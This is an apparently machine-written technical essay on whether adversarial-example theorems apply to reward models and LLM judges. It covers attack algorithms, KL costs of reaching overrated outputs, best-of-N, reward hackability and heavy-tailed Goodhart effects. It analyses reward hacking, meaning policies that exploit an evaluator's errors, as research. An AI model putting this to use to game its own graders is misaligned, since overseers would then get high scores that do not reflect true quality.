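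A reward model outputs a number, so the original law applies to it more directly. Suppose developers train one on 100,000 noisy ratings. If each input is a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises a reply, a smooth fit takes on the order of 400 million parameters, fewer than many language models have. If each input instead has 4,096 numbers for each of 1,000 words, the estimate rises to 400 billion. Reward models usually learn from comparisons rather than ratings, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues extended laws of this kind to common classification losses, including the usual one for comparisons.

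Even where the law applies, it guarantees only that the score is steep somewhere. If L is at least 10, there are two inputs whose scores differ by about 10 times the distance between them. Those inputs may be far from anything a policy would write, and the jump may be correct, as when a reversed sign ruins a proof. If the jump is wrong, the error may be that one input scores too low, which a policy would not learn to exploit. The law does not apply if the developer stops training before the model memorises the noise.

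### How much of the input space does a network call a cat?

A Lipschitz constant measures how steeply a network's output changes at its steepest point, but it doesn't measure how many inputs the network misjudges. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set for the class "cat", they started from random static and followed the network's gradient until its confidence passed 90%.

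They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, mainly using the participation ratio. This ratio is 1 if all the variation is along one line and equals the number of dimensions if the samples vary equally in every direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy, the samples' ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real pictures of a class. The samples looked like static to people.

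Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets. The most robust had participation ratios of about 250, still far above those of real pictures. In one network with 71% accuracy under attack, some samples were recognisable as deer, dogs and horses. These came from classes with ratios between 80 and 140.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that the high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every input. They calculated the distance from a random image to an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, in the space of CIFAR-10 images. The squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but changing every pixel value by the usual limit of 8/255 moves an image a distance of only 1.7. In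 this calculation, the distance shrinks as the dimension rises, as they propose, but not enough to account for changes as small as real attacks use.

A high measured dimension may also be largely a result of the set being close to every starting point, not the explanation for it. Strictly speaking, every one of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions, even in robust networks, because a small enough change to any member leaves the confidence above 90%. The participation ratio instead describes the points where the search stopped. The search starts from static that varies equally in all directions. If it reaches "cat" after a short move, its end points keep nearly all of that variation, which makes the ratio high.

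The experiments on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, are closer to the problem of a fixed evaluator. Real pictures of cats score about 0.3 for a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that score at least 0.6 and found them for every caption they tried, including a string of random letters. These images also looked like static. They scored about twice as high as correct answers, so a process that selects the highest score would choose them over real photographs. The search could find them because it could change every pixel and use the gradient.

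### Finding nearby errors in a reasonable time

Gradients make searching easy, but the concentration theorems also cover error regions that no gradient leads to. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that, for inputs made of n independent coordinates, an attacker can still find an error nearby in Hamming distance in time polynomial in n.

Their attacker only needs to draw random inputs and check whether a given input is an error, so it doesn't need access to the network's weights. It goes through the coordinates in order, each time using random samples to estimate how likely the input is to be an error if the remaining coordinates are drawn at random. If some value of the current coordinate would raise that chance by about 1/√n or more, the attacker uses it. It may also replace a value that would lower the chance, and otherwise it leaves the coordinate alone. Because the chance can never exceed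 1, the attacker can make only about √n such increases.

This first attack is efficient only if errors are fairly common. For inputs with a million coordinates and an error rate of 10%, it needs at most 46,000 changes on average to turn 99% of inputs into errors. At an error rate of 1%, that upper bound rises to 460,000, although the existence theorem shows that about 3,000 changes are enough.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) closed this gap in *Computational Concentration of Measure*. Their method finds an error within a constant multiple of the distance in the existence theorem, in time polynomial in n and the inverse of the error rate. It measures each coordinate's effect on the chance of an error multiplicatively, which suits rare errors better. They also extended the result to Gaussian inputs under the l1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes.

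To be efficient, the attacker has to adapt its search to what it has already found. Etesami and colleagues proved that it needs exponentially many test inputs if it must choose them all in advance. An efficient attacker also has to test inputs far from the original, even though it is looking for an error close by, because the distant tests show which early changes make an error more likely later.

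The same methods make the attack on training data practical. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker can choose the replacement examples as the data arrive, without seeing later examples, as long as it can run the learning algorithm and recognise a bad result.

### Sequences whose parts depend on each other

The words in a text depend on one another, so the theorem for independent coordinates does not apply to them. Both papers extend their attacks to dependent sequences, but under different rules. The sequence appears one item at a time, and the attacker may override an item just after it appears. Each later item is then drawn based on everything before it, including the override. Etesami and colleagues prove that an attacker can still make an event of probability 1% almost certain with about √n overrides, times a logarithmic factor and a constant.

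This closely resembles a language model writing one word at a time. If 1% of the 1,000-word texts a model might write are overrated, the formula gives about 100 overrides, ignoring the unknown constant, to make an overrated text 99% likely. The final text may look nothing like the one the model would otherwise have written, because every word after the first override may differ. The theorem therefore shows that the writing process can be steered toward an overrated text, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists within a few words of a given essay.

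Someone who wants only one overrated text does not need the method, since about 100 ordinary samples would usually include one. Recognising it is harder. The attacks assume that the searcher can check whether an input is an error, which for an evaluator means knowing the text's true value as well as its score. With only the score, the same algorithm will find high-scoring texts, but some of them may deserve their scores.

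### Errors that are hard to find

These efficient attacks do not cover every distribution or distance, so a classifier might still be safe because its errors are too hard to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, used digital signatures to construct a task where a classifier is safe for this reason. A digital signature is a short code that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce.

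The construction starts with any classifier that has nearby errors and attaches to each input a signature of its contents. The new classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures and otherwise answers as before. An attacker who alters the contents therefore needs a new valid signature. Such a signature exists, and adding it is a small change because signatures are short, so the classifier still has adversarial examples by the usual definition. But the attacker would have to forge the signature, which is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

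Every input also carries its own public key, so the learner needs no secret information. An attacker could try to replace that key with one whose matching secret key it knows. Garg and colleagues prevent this by encoding the key with an error-correcting code, which makes any two encoded keys differ in too many places for a small change to swap them. They also constructed a task in which the classifier must label every input. An attacker with unlimited computing power can make the classifier wrong about half the time, but an efficient attacker almost never succeeds.

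The efficient attack for independent coordinates fails on the signed inputs because a valid signature depends on all of the contents. The version for sequences still works on them, because the later items are redrawn after each override and the altered contents would receive a fresh key and a genuine signature.

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If unlimited attackers can fool a classifier substantially more often than efficient ones can, and the inputs are easy to sample, then there are puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, even in typical cases. A defence of this kind therefore relies on some hard computational problem. It is still unknown whether natural tasks such as image classification can benefit from such a defence, but ordinary networks do not already have one, since gradient attacks succeed against them.

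A signature shows that nobody has altered an input since a trusted source signed it, but an evaluator has to judge whether an output, such as an essay, deserves a high score. A policy in training writes its outputs itself, so there is also no trusted original to compare them with.

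## Do the theorems carry over to reward models and judges?

An attack on a classifier starts with an existing input and alters it slightly, whereas a policy writes every response itself. Applying the theorems to a reward model or a judge therefore means finding a counterpart for each of their terms. For a single prompt, the natural translation is:

| In the theorems | In training against a score |
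|---|---|
| An input | A response |
| The data distribution | The reference policy, meaning the policy before training against the score |
| The error region | The overrated set |
| The distance between two inputs | The KL divergence between two policies |
| An attacker alters one given input | Training alters the probability of every response |

We can treat responses as the inputs and overrated responses as the errors, because the theorem from Mahloujifar and colleagues covers any event that is not too improbable. This includes a reward model or judge overrating a response.

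The distance is harder to carry over. The theorems limit how far one response is from another, whereas developers who limit a policy's movement usually limit how far one probability distribution is from another.

### How many tokens separate a response from an overrated one?

Consider first the case where the original theorem works. Suppose every response has 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the reference policy draws each token independently of the others, and the evaluator overrates one response in 1,000. These numbers are made up for illustration.

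Let f be the smallest number of tokens one would have to change to make a given response overrated. Changing a single token changes f by at most 1. If the n tokens are independent, McDiarmid's inequality therefore implies that the probability of f being at least b below its average is at most e^(−2b²/n). The same bound holds for f being at least b above its average.

If the average of f is a, then f is below its average by a on the overrated set, where f is 0. A response falls in this set with probability 0.001, so e^(−2a²/n) must be at least 0.001, which means that a is at most √(n · ln(1,000)/2), or about 58.8. By the same inequality, no more than 1% of responses have an f more than 48.0 above the average. The two numbers add up to about 107, so changing about 107 tokens is enough to turn 99% of responses into overrated ones. Talagrand's bound, which Mahloujifar and colleagues use for independent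 coordinates, also gives about 107.

That is roughly one token in nine, which most readers would notice. At 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 1,068 changes, about 1% of the text.

### Real text breaks the premise

No language model draws its tokens independently. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the distribution of each token depends on everything the model has written so far, and that a rare event often depends on the whole text.

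The calculation can fail when tokens depend on one another. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt in English 999 times out of 1,000 and in French otherwise, and a judge overrates every French answer and no English one. The overrated set still has probability 0.001, but turning an English answer into a French one means changing nearly all of its 1,000 tokens, so the average of f is close to 1,000 instead of at most 59.

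The general theorem correctly guarantees nothing here. It requires the probability of the overrated set to exceed the concentration function, which is the largest share of responses that can lie farther than a given distance from a set holding half of the probability. The French answers are far from any set of English ones, so the concentration function is at least 0.001 at every distance short of a complete rewrite.

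Responses to real prompts probably fall into many such clusters, since an answer can be a yes or a no, a refusal, a poem or a computer program. There is some indirect evidence for this. Yang and colleagues report on a method that searches for new outputs by altering ones it already has. It found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000, which they attribute to its difficulty in finding isolated groups of outputs. But the search could have failed for other reasons, and nobody counted the edits between the groups.

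The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much a text has changed. Inserting one word at the start shifts every later token, so it counts as changing nearly the whole text. Replacing "now" with "not" counts as one change but can reverse the meaning.

The edits may also make the response incoherent. When tokens are independent, the policy might have written any mixture of common tokens, but in real writing a token has to fit its neighbours. If each of 107 replacements makes a response 1,000 times less probable, the edited version is 10^321 times less probable than the original, and in practice the reference policy will never produce it.

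An evaluator may well overrate such strings. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that reward models for language still give high scores to gibberish, which is why developers penalise KL divergence during training. Every ordinary response may therefore be a few edits away from an error that has almost no probability under the reference policy. The theorems about error regions don't predict these errors, because those theorems assume an error region with appreciable probability. The attacks on dependent sequences avoid gibberish by letting the model rewrite the text that follows each change, but the result may then not resemble the original.

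### What it costs a policy to reach a rare set

For a policy in training, the size of the change in its probabilities needed to produce an overrated response matters, not the number of edits between that response and a typical one. KL divergence measures this change by averaging, over responses from the new policy, the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one.

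Suppose the overrated set has probability p under the reference policy, and the new policy produces only responses in that set. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is smallest when each response in the set has 1/p times its reference probability. The divergence is then exactly ln(1/p), because the ratio of new to reference probability is 1/p for every response the new policy produces. Any other policy that stays within the set has a larger divergence, because it also changes the relative probabilities of the responses there.

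Reaching an overrated set takes 6.9 nats if its probability p is 0.001, and 13.8 nats if p is one in a million. For a given p, the figure is the same whether the responses have 1,000 tokens or 100,000, and whether the set is scattered among ordinary responses or far away from all of them.

Going only part of the way is much cheaper. If the new policy produces overrated responses with probability q, the smallest possible KL divergence is q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Some worked values, in nats, are:

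| Probability under the reference policy | Cost of reaching 10% | Cost of reaching 50% | Cost of reaching 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.7 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

These divergences can look negligible when averaged over a long response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) sets out the standard rule that the KL divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so 6.9 nats over 1,000 tokens averages only 0.007 per token. But the divergence need not be spread evenly. In the example with two languages, almost all of the 6.9 nats comes from the policy's choice of a French first word, and almost none from the tokens after it.

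Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why developers use KL divergence for this purpose. If the reference policy is very unlikely to produce some bad outcome, a policy with a small enough KL divergence from it is also unlikely to produce it. They point out that total variation distance, another common measure, works much worse, because a limit of 5% would let a policy do something 5% of the time that the reference policy never does.

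But the limit has to be very small, because the number of nats needed to make a rare outcome likely grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. By the formula above, a limit of 1 nat would still allow the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome to rise to about 6%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the reference policy itself can make bad behaviour cheap. They consider an idealised reference policy that predicts what a trusted person would do by weighing every computer program that fits the person's past actions, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of those programs imitate the person until a particular new event occurs and then pursue reward. Before the event, no data can rule them out. If the switch adds 20 bits to a program's length, the switching version keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, so a policy can follow it for about 14 nats. (The figure of 20 bits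 is an illustration, and a real switch might need a much longer program.)

This penalty does not depend on how safely the person behaved. More training data helps only by making simple events that have never happened harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They say present systems are too weak to show the failure in exactly this form.

Training may also fail to find the set even when reaching it takes few nats. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy writes, and a one-in-a-billion response turns up about once in a billion samples. Yang and colleagues studied how to make such rare events common enough to estimate their probabilities. They adjusted the weights of two small language models using a signal that rewarded partial progress towards the event. For one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million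 and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with the training included. Methods that reinforced only outputs they had already observed could fail on such events. An evaluator's score can guide training in the same way if it rises gradually as responses get closer to the overrated ones.

### Choosing the best of N samples

The simplest search against an evaluator draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers long used the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N for the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference policy. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while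 the formula grows without limit as N increases. For long responses, which almost never repeat exactly, the formula is nearly right.

For N = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats. If the overrated set has probability 0.001 and outscores everything else, the best of 1,000 samples is overrated whenever at least one sample comes from that set, which happens 63% of the time. With 5,000 samples the probability rises to 99.3%, and the formula gives 7.5 nats. The search does not require gradients, access to the evaluator's weights or a definition of which responses are near each other.

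Beirami and colleagues also proved that the selected response outscores a fresh sample from the reference policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time. At N = 1,000, this upper bound is 99.9%. When nearly all high scores are deserved, this is a large improvement for a small change in the policy. Beirami and colleagues regard a small KL divergence as a sign that the model has kept its abilities. But in the example above, the win rate would look excellent while most of the selected responses were bad.

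Best-of-N sampling limits how often a rare error can be exploited, and the KL divergence doesn't show this limit. A response can be selected only if it is among the N samples, so best-of-N can make any response or set of responses at most N times as probable as before. If the reference policy produces an overrated response one time in a million, the best of 1,000 samples is overrated at most 0.1% of the time. By the formula for partial moves, a different policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy, 5.9 nats, could produce an overrated response about 48% of the time, nearly 500 times that limit.

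The limit on how far best-of-N can move from the reference policy also depends on the direction of measurement. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits under several measures. If the average runs over the reference policy's responses instead of the selected ones, the limit for N = 1,000 is about 992 nats. It is so high because the best of 1,000 samples is almost never one of the low-scoring responses that the reference policy often produces.

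### Which errors a search for high scores will use

The theorems count every error, but a search for high scores exploits only errors that let a bad response outscore the good ones. A stronger search can therefore make the problem worse or better, depending on how high the bad responses rank. Take an overrated set with probability 0.001 again, but suppose its responses score higher than only 90% of what the reference policy writes, and the top 10% are scored correctly. The best of 10 samples is overrated about 0.4% of the time, four times as often as a single sample. The best of 100 is overrated only about three times in a million, because the samples almost always include a good response with a higher score. The set has the same probability as before and could be just as near to typical responses, but searching harder now nearly eliminates the problem.

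The theorems about boundaries carry over even less well, because a changed verdict need not be wrong. A commenter on the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the example of business plans, where a tiny change can occasionally change the outcome enormously, so the true boundary between profitable and unprofitable plans may be extremely intricate. Another participant replies that an intricate boundary still exists, and that the worry is about artificial plans on which a learned approximation of it fails. Both can be right, and an intricate boundary makes it harder to learn an accurate evaluator.

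The theorems also don't limit the size of an error. They treat a response that deserves 8.9 and scores 9 the same as one that deserves 0 and scores 9, if both are in the overrated set. A policy that moves entirely into that set might therefore lose almost nothing or almost everything, depending on how large the overestimates are among the highest scores, and especially on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not extremely rare.

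### Does a search for high scores become a search for errors?

Several writers have extended concerns about adversarial examples to evaluators, relying more on experience with attacks than on concentration of measure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* subjectively rates the risk that a model will exploit the systems that help train it. It rates reinforcement learning against a learned reward model as high risk, because the model can earn reward by exploiting the reward model. It rates imitation of human demonstrations as low to medium risk, because the model gains little by exploiting another system.

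Its main example is KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Researchers trained a policy to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The policy won 97% of its games. It played legal moves from the start of each game rather than making a small change to an existing game. The search for a winning policy has the same form as a policy's search against a fixed evaluator, although KataGo is an opponent and not a grader.

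*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a function that judges actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs is unsafe to use as the target of an enormous search for unnatural inputs. It quotes a 2018 disagreement about whether such errors will last. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected learned functions to keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and thought that more computing power alone would not remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data. The essay cautiously favours Christiano's view, partly because changes designed to fool robust image classifiers also change what people see.

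Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, disagree about whether an agent will seek out plans that its value function overrates. One argues that it will, because its planning component looks for the plan with the highest predicted value. Another objects that the existence of such plans does not mean that the agent will steer towards them. On this view, rewarding an agent for making diamonds strengthens its habits of thinking about how to make diamonds, but gives it no reason to look for objects that it would merely mistake for diamonds. The first participant answers that a new environment can cause errors that never arose in training, and that the agent's search will then find them.

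The objection has some force for an agent that chooses which plans to consider, because an error in scoring a plan has no effect if the agent never considers that plan. It has no force for best-of-N, which selects the highest-scoring response even if the score is an error. Reinforcement learning lies in between. The policy determines which responses are tried, but when it samples an overrated response that scores higher than the alternatives, training reinforces that response whether or not the policy was searching for errors. The dispute therefore depends largely on how probable overrated responses are under the policy as it changes, and little on how many edits separate them from ordinary responses.

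### Nearby errors are neither necessary nor sufficient

Grader errors near every response do not by themselves make optimization go wrong. For example, a hypothetical grader marks solutions to a mathematics problem out of 10. It gives every correct solution a 10, and every solution with a wrong final answer a 6 when it deserves 0. Changing one digit of a correct final answer produces an overrated solution, so every response is either overrated or one token away from one that is. Selecting for the highest score still favours correct solutions, provided that the policy sometimes finds them.

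The other grader is the judge that overrates French answers. Suppose it gives every French answer a 10, however bad, and every English answer the score it deserves, which is never more than 9. Then 99.9% of responses are hundreds of tokens from the nearest error, and a defender who checked only small edits would find nothing wrong. But a policy that maximizes the score will write only in French, with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original policy. So errors near typical responses are not necessary for a policy to exploit the grader either.

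Tests on real evaluators also suggest that resistance to small edits and resistance to optimization are separate properties. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution, using simple alterations, gradient-based search and reinforcement learning. Each method exposed different weaknesses. Policies trained with reinforcement learning reached nearly perfect scores, but their answers did not become more accurate.

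An argument that optimization must go wrong therefore needs a basis other than the closeness of errors. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) calls the exploitation of evaluators a "structural inevitability" on the grounds that an evaluator measures fewer aspects of quality than people care about. It builds on a 1991 economics result by Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

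## What is proved about optimizing against an imperfect evaluator?

Several theorems about optimizing against an imperfect evaluator compare policies instead of inputs. Every policy has an average score and an average true value over the outputs it produces. If raising the average score always raised the average true value, developers could optimize against the evaluator safely, however many errors it made.

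### Almost any imperfect score can misrank two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score hackable if one policy can have a higher average score than another but a lower average true value. Their main theorem is that when policies can mix outputs freely, every score is hackable unless it gives all policies the same average or ranks them in the same order as the true value does.

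Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. Answers A and C have true values of 10 and 0, and their scores match. Answer B has a true value of 7 but scores 6. A policy that answers A 65% of the time and C otherwise averages 6.5 in both score and true value. It therefore scores higher than a policy that always answers B, even though its true value is lower. Such reversals are impossible only if B scores exactly 7.

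The general proof works the same way. For any policy, one mixture of the best and worst policies has the same average score, and one has the same average true value. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture between them has a higher average than the policy on one measure and a lower average on the other. Under an unhackable score, every policy must therefore lie at the same relative position between the worst and the best as it does under the true value.

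This argument uses policies that can pick a strategy at random at the start and then stick to it. Skalse and colleagues extended the theorem to agents that choose each action based only on their current situation. The average reward of such an agent is a weighted sum of its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each situation, so the same conclusion holds for any set of policies that contains all the small adjustments of at least one of its members. The conclusion still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the highest score, because that set also meets this condition.

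In the example with three answers, the score is hackable, but maximizing it still produces A, the best answer. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict and warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A reversal makes a score hackable even if it is tiny or training would never visit either policy. The same is true if the reversal involves an excellent policy with a low score, which a search for high scores is unlikely to find.

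### Safe scores for a finite set of policies

If only finitely many policies are possible, imperfect scores can be safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. An evaluator that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen.

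The first evaluator is safe only because the robot cannot act at random. If it could, it could clean the attic half the time and do nothing the rest of the time, for an average score of 0.5 and an average true value of 0.5. This would score higher than cleaning only the kitchen, which has a score of 0, even though cleaning only the kitchen has a higher true value of 1.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the general theorem for finite sets. In the corrected version, if the visit counts of the policies do not all lie on one straight line, then for any true reward there is an unhackable score that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so the score at the first tie loses a distinction between policies without reversing any.

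The condition about straight lines ensures that there is a path along which the policies never all tie. Consider three policies that answer A 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and B otherwise. Any score that prefers A ranks them in one order, and any score that prefers B reverses that order. A score that is indifferent between A and B is trivial because all three policies tie. The original theorem fails here because no nontrivial score lies between the two orders.

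The safe score in this proof may differ from the true value by as little as one tie. So the theorem does not make a reward model learned from data likely to be safe, even over a finite set of policies.

### Planning with an imperfect world model

An agent with a correct reward can also go wrong if its world model is inaccurate. A world model is a learned prediction of what an agent's actions will lead to, and agents can use one to plan or train without acting in the real world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that a world model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains some policy and all small adjustments to it, unless the model is trivial or equivalent to reality.

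The proof by Skalse and colleagues does not carry over directly, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities that a world model predicts. The newer proof instead uses the directions in which the predicted value and the real value rise fastest at each policy. If the directions differ at some policy, some small adjustment to that policy raises one value and lowers the other, which gives a reversed pair. If they agree at every policy in a small region, the two values rank all policies in the same order. The step from that region to all policies works because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines it everywhere. The same argument gives another proof of the theorem about scores.

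For finite sets, the paper shows that the guarantee for scores does not carry over to world models. Its counterexample uses three policies, one that always earns the reward, one that never does and one that sometimes does. The counterexample is harmless, though, because every possible world model ranks these policies correctly, leaving no imperfect ranking that could be safe or unsafe.

The paper also gives a positive result for larger reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any single step, measured by total variation distance. The world model and reality can disagree about two policies by more than ε each only if the agent plans further ahead than

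H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

steps. (Strictly, H limits the effective horizon, a measure of how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.) If δ is 1% and ε is 1, the reward for one perfect step, H is 11. Reducing δ to 0.01% raises it to 101. A model that is 100 times as accurate therefore allows planning about nine times as far ahead.

### Low average error

That guarantee requires a limit on the world model's error in every situation. For a reward model, developers usually know only the average error on test data, which is much weaker information. As Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) state in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one.

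For example, the judge that overrates only French answers might give them 10 points when they deserve 0. If one in a million of the reference policy's answers is French, the judge's average error on that policy's answers is 0.00001 points. The policy with the highest average score may still lose 9 points of true value. If French answers were half as common, the average error would halve, but this policy would be just as bad, and the KL divergence needed to reach it would rise by only 0.7 nats.

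Average error does give a guarantee if the policy cannot change much. If no response becomes more than M times as probable as before, the average error can grow at most M-fold. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples makes no response more than 1,000 times as probable, so it raises the average error to at most 0.01 points in this example. The guarantee holds only if the test data resemble the reference policy's responses.

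### Where improvement turns into loss

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why training often helps at first and does harm later, which reversed pairs do not explain. The paper represents each policy by its visit counts, so the possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The score and the true value each correspond to a direction in this space, and the angle between these directions measures how much the two disagree.

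For one prompt with three possible answers, the polytope is a triangle, and each point in it gives the probabilities of the three answers. Suppose the answers have these scores and true values:

| Answer | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A policy that gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each has an average score of 6 and an average true value of 4.7. The score rises fastest if C becomes less common and A and B more common. When C disappears, the policy answers A 56% of the time and B 44% of the time, with an average score of 9.1 and an average true value of 6.8. The only way left to raise the score is to replace B with A, which takes the score up to 10 and the true value down to 5.

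Here, the score and the true value increase fastest in directions 37 degrees apart. As long as the angle is below 90 degrees, the first stretch of steepest ascent from inside the polytope always raises the true value. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true value. Karwowski and colleagues also proved that along such a path the score rises more slowly after each turn, per unit of distance the policy moves. This makes the true value more likely to fall as training continues.

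Their stopping rule uses this slowdown as a warning. If a developer knows that the angle between the score and the true value is at most θ, a step is guaranteed to do no harm only if its direction is within 90 − θ degrees of the score's direction. The score's gain per unit of distance must therefore be at least sin θ times the highest possible rate. Stopping as soon as the rate of gain falls below that level gives the best worst-case true value along the path, provided that this rate never rises.

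In the example with three answers, the second stretch gains score at 19% of the rate of the first. For an angle of 37 degrees the threshold is 60%, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the true value peaks. If the developer knew the angle was below 10 degrees, the threshold would be 17% and training would continue to A. That would be correct, because A also has a higher true value than B whenever the angle is that small.

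Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small artificial environments, including grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one. In 19.3% of cases, the true value first rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. That percentage depends on how they built the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens with learned reward models.

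The stopping rule prevented all these drops, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might fall. It also needs a reliable limit on the angle. If the limit is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Estimating visit counts in a large environment can also be slow and noisy.

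### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The geometric account leaves out how bad the largest errors are, which matters when a search can reach very high scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score U as the sum of the true value V and an error X. They study what happens when a developer maximizes the average score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reference policy.

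The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

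This follows from the form of the best policy, which multiplies the probability of each response by e^(λU), where λ is larger when the penalty is weaker, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Since U = V + X, the factor e^(λU) is the product of e^(λV) and e^(λX). When V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The policy therefore has the same average true value as if the developer had optimized V directly with the same penalty, although the error makes its KL divergence larger.

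This argument requires e^(λX) to have a finite average for every λ, which is true of Gaussian errors. The paper also counts errors with exactly exponential tails as light-tailed, but for them no best policy exists once the penalty is weak enough.

If V is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s², then the expected true value of a response with score u is

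u / (1 + s²).

True value makes up half of any high score when s² = 1 and a fifth when s² = 4. The best policy at a given KL divergence has an average true value of √(2 · KL / (1 + s²)). At 8 nats, this is 2.8 for s² = 1 and 1.8 for s² = 4. Larger errors reduce the gain in true value from optimization but never make optimization harmful.

Heavy-tailed errors change this completely. The table compares Gaussian errors with errors from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution that Kwa and colleagues use as an illustration. Both kinds of error have variance 3, and V has the same Gaussian distribution as before.

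| Score of the response | Expected true value, Gaussian error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

If the errors are Gaussian, a response that scores 10 is most likely a fairly good one with a fairly large error. The highest-scoring of a million samples would typically score a little under 10 and have a true value of about 2.4. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a response that scores 10 is most likely an ordinary one with an enormous error. The highest-scoring of a million samples would then usually score around 100, and its true value would average about 0.03.

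A KL penalty does not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues proved that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches the target on average while staying within the limit. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to about c/t, for a chosen constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the inverse of those responses' original probability, and for a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as t grows.

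In the example with the t-distribution, a policy could produce a response with an error above 10,000 once in every 1,000 responses. This would raise the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Errors above a million, once in every 100,000 responses, would give the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With Gaussian errors of the same variance, an increase of 15 requires 28 nats.

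The average true value of such a policy is about the same as before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, because the policy behaves normally almost all the time and the optimization has only been wasted. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training may lead to other high-scoring policies, and that a bounded score, such as a mark out of 10, rules out the problem.

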